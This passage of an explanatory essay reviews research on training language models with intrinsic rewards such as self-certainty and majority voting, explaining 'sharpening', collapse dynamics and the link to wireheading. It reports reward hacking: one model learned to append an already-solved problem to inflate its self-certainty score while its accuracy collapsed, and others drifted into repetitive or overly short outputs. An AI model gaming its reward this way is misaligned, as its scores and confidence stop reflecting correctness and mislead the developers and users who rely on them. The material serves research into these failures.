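The copy rewarded for self-certainty did nearly as well in mathematics as the copy trained with an answer key, and did better in programming, which neither had practised. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the self-certainty reward encourages a model to write out reasoning it can follow. On programming tasks, their models began explaining their approach before writing the code. After training, the first copy's self-certainty also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other copy's did, even though the first copy was more confident overall.

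The two kinds of reward can also work in sequence. A model rewarded for self-certainty on one pass through the problems and for correct answers on the next scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% for a model rewarded for correct answers on both passes.

### Cheaper ways to be confident

Zhao and colleagues also found that the method can fail in several ways. When they used the entropy reward on the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already tended to repeat itself, the model came to produce the same character whatever the prompt. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it has low entropy.

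In another test, they had a fixed copy of the original model calculate self-certainty. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to add a second problem, already solved, to the end of its answer. This raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. The exploit didn't appear when the current version of the model did the scoring. Prasad and colleagues had frozen their scoring model as a safeguard, but here the frozen scorer was easier to exploit.

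The third failure came from optimising self-certainty directly. Intuitor usually treats each response's self-certainty as a fixed score and makes higher-scoring responses more likely, so the model has to produce a response that scores better than its other attempts. Zhao and colleagues also tried adjusting the network to raise self-certainty itself. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed. Direct optimisation removes the need to produce a higher-scoring response, so training can make the probabilities more extreme without improving the response.

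### Sharpening

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that these rewards all have the same basic effect, which they call sharpening. Answers the model already favors become more likely, and the rest less likely.

The mathematics is simple for a single question. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the current model. The best new probabilities under a reward r are then

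```
new p = old p × exp(r / β) / (a constant that makes the total 1)
```

If the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its old probability and β is 1, then exp(r/β) is just the old probability. The update therefore squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a question has two possible answers, with probabilities 0.60 and 0.40. After one update, the first has

```
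0.60² / (0.60² + 0.40²) = 0.36 / 0.52 = 0.692
```

Repeating the update gives 0.835 and then 0.962. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the same thing happens if the answer that started at 0.60 is wrong.

The table shows how many of 100 such questions the model gets right on average if its preferred answer is correct on 70 of them, and if it is correct on 30.

| Updates | Probability of preferred answer | Right, if preferred answer is correct on 70 | Right, if correct on 30 |
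|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 54 | 46 |
| 1 | 0.692 | 58 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.835 | 63 | 37 |
| 3 | 0.962 | 68 | 32 |

In the 70-question case, the model gets 14 more questions right without learning the answer to any of them. It improves because it now rarely gives its second choice, which it originally gave 40% of the time. Its score can approach 70 but not pass it, and the designer could have reached 70 without any training by sampling many answers to each question from the original model and taking the most common one.

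He and colleagues prove a similar result for a majority-vote reward, which samples several responses and rewards those that agree with the most common answer. The probability of that answer approaches 1 as long as it stays the most common and every update makes some progress. They checked this on four problems. In one, the leading answer's share of the samples rose from less than 7% to 99% after 50 updates.

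They also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using an entropy-type reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident without changing whether its top answer was right. In the other three, its top answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

### Rise and collapse

For their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On three competition tests, the model trained with the majority-vote reward at first matched or outperformed a copy trained on the correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Changing the training settings affected when the collapse happened, but even with the most stable combination they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

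In one comparison of five intrinsic rewards, which are calculated from the model's own outputs, all five eventually failed. Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest. Rewarding the total probability of a response made responses too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. The two entropy-based rewards led to repetition.

Intuitor's stable results are consistent with this, because Zhao and colleagues may have stopped training well before any collapse. Two passes through 7,500 problems, at 128 problems per update, take about 120 updates.

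He and colleagues compare how long different models last before collapsing by using the Model Collapse Step, the update at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy measures how well the votes match the rewards that an answer key would have given. In seven models, collapse took between 14 and 195 updates. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers, so the test could help a developer choose a model to train. It uses less than a fifth as many tokens as full training. He and colleagues also say that the test needs no answer key, which is puzzling because reward accuracy, as they define it, can't be calculated without one.

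He et al. think intrinsic rewards are still useful for training on small sets of problems. In runs of 600 updates, training on 32 or 128 problems didn't cause collapse, but training on 512 or more did. A model could therefore practise on the questions it has been asked to solve. When they tried this with 40 competition problems, the model improved on those problems and on a separate test.

For larger-scale training, they recommend rewards from outside the model, such as the output of a compiler or proof checker. In their own experiment, the model had to combine numbers into an expression with a given value, then judge whether it had succeeded. Accuracy rose from just over 60% to over 80% for the version that was best at following instructions. This is a less clear example of an outside reward because the model still graded itself, as in Africa and Ting's experiment, but checking an expression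 is much easier than finding one.

### Why more problems can make things worse

Sharpening explains the early gains better than it explains the collapse. In the 70-question example, accuracy levels off near 70 and stays there. If each question sharpened separately, it also shouldn't matter whether the model practised on 100 questions or 10,000.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that the problems affect one another because they share the network's parameters. Ding's simplest model has N yes-or-no problems and a majority-vote reward with three samples per problem. The log-odds of answering yes to problem i are

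```
zᵢ = uᵢ + λ × v
```

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is a bias shared by all of them, and λ is the strength of the sharing. If p is the probability of yes, training pushes the problem towards yes with an average force of

```
F = p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)
```

A negative value is a push towards no.

Suppose a model answers yes with probability 0.6 on half the problems and no with probability 0.6 on the other half. The pushes on v from the two halves cancel. Then sampling noise moves v slightly towards yes, so the probability of yes on the first half rises to 0.65 and the probability of no on the second half falls to 0.55. The pushes are now 0.068 towards yes and 0.025 towards no, so v moves further towards yes. If this continues long enough, the model answers yes to every problem.

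The drift reverses on problems where the model starts out confident. If both halves start at 0.9 and noise moves them to 0.92 and 0.88, the pushes are 0.062 towards yes and 0.080 towards no. The push towards no is larger, so v returns to where it was. The switch from drifting to returning happens at a probability of about 0.79.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the problems become confident before the shared bias takes over. Each problem gets only 1/N of the training, so with more problems each one takes longer to become confident. The shared bias learns from all of them and doesn't slow down. In Ding's simulations, collapse became likely above a critical number of problems, roughly

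```
2.64 / (λ² × ln(0.096 / F at the start))
```

With λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.62, this is about 510. Halving λ would quadruple it. When every problem had a starting probability above 0.79, no answer changed in any simulation, even when training lasted up to ten times longer.

Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. A version built so that no shared bias could affect its answers collapsed in 0 of 168 runs. Adding a strong shared bias back made it collapse in 335 of 336 runs. This is good evidence that sharing causes this kind of collapse.

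Confidence protected against collapse less in the Transformer than in the simulated problems. According to the theory, the most confident ordinary network should have been stable, but it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Predictions based on measurements of the networks before they were trained on votes matched the outcome 71% of the time, while predicting collapse every time would have matched 73%. Ding did not test any pretrained language models.

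### Where the two accounts differ

Both studies find that training on votes makes each problem's leading answer more likely, that large problem sets are riskier than small ones, and that models with less certain starting answers collapse sooner. He et al. attribute collapse to confidence that doesn't match correctness, but correctness plays no part in Ding's theory. The simulated model initially preferred the right answer on 80% of its problems and still fell to 50%, which is chance.

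One of He and colleagues' own experiments seems to favor Ding on this point. They chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong and trained the model on those answers. If mismatched confidence were enough to cause collapse, this run should have collapsed quickly, but it remained stable and the model improved on other tests. He and colleagues say this is because a small training set changes the model's behavior only locally, which is compatible with Ding's account.

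He et al. and Ding also disagree about whether collapse is inevitable. He et al. conclude that it is a basic limit of intrinsic rewards. In Ding's theory, a model can avoid collapse on any number of problems if it starts confident enough, or if sharpening its answers to one problem strongly sharpens its answers to the others. The Transformer results are a reason not to rely on this yet. Ding's analysis also covers only majority voting. A habit of writing short or repetitive responses could act as a shared bias too, but this is untested.

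Ding's attempted remedy somewhat supports He and colleagues' preference for outside checks. Ding added a bonus for balancing yes and no answers, which stopped the Transformer from always giving the same answer. But the model then split the questions evenly by an arbitrary rule, with high confidence, and its accuracy was still no better than chance.

### Is this wireheading?

The late stage of this training fits the broad definition of wireheading, because confidence or agreement is rewarded as a stand-in for success and rises while success falls. The same wrong answer to the same question can earn more reward after training than before, only because the model has become surer of it. The early stage doesn't fit the definition, because accuracy is rising too.

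Majority-vote training raises the signal by making popular answers more popular, without an agent that raises it on purpose. The parcel robot forged its records because it predicted what it would later believe, but majority-vote training requires no such prediction. Ding's simulated problems are only a list of numbers, with no plans and no representation of their own confidence, yet they end with a reward of 0.999 and an accuracy of 50%.

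A model can learn even the trick of adding a solved problem without planning to. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the larger Qwen2.5-7B sometimes went on to an unrelated problem before they had trained it. If a few responses already do this and happen to score higher, training will make such responses more common. A model that understood the reward might find such tricks faster, but these experiments don't show that the models understood it.

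One remedy for wireheading is to have an agent judge plans by its present goals, which removes its reason to deceive itself. This doesn't help when a language model is trained on its own confidence, because the model isn't choosing a plan. The training algorithm changes the model's confidence directly, without giving it any evidence. A rational agent's credence can't be expected to rise from 0.60 to 0.96 like this, because its expected future credence must equal its current one (conservation of expected evidence).

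The change also destroys information that a user might want. Before training, a user who saw a probability of 0.60 on one question and 0.90 on another might know to check the first answer. After three of the squaring updates, the probabilities would be 0.96 and almost exactly 1.
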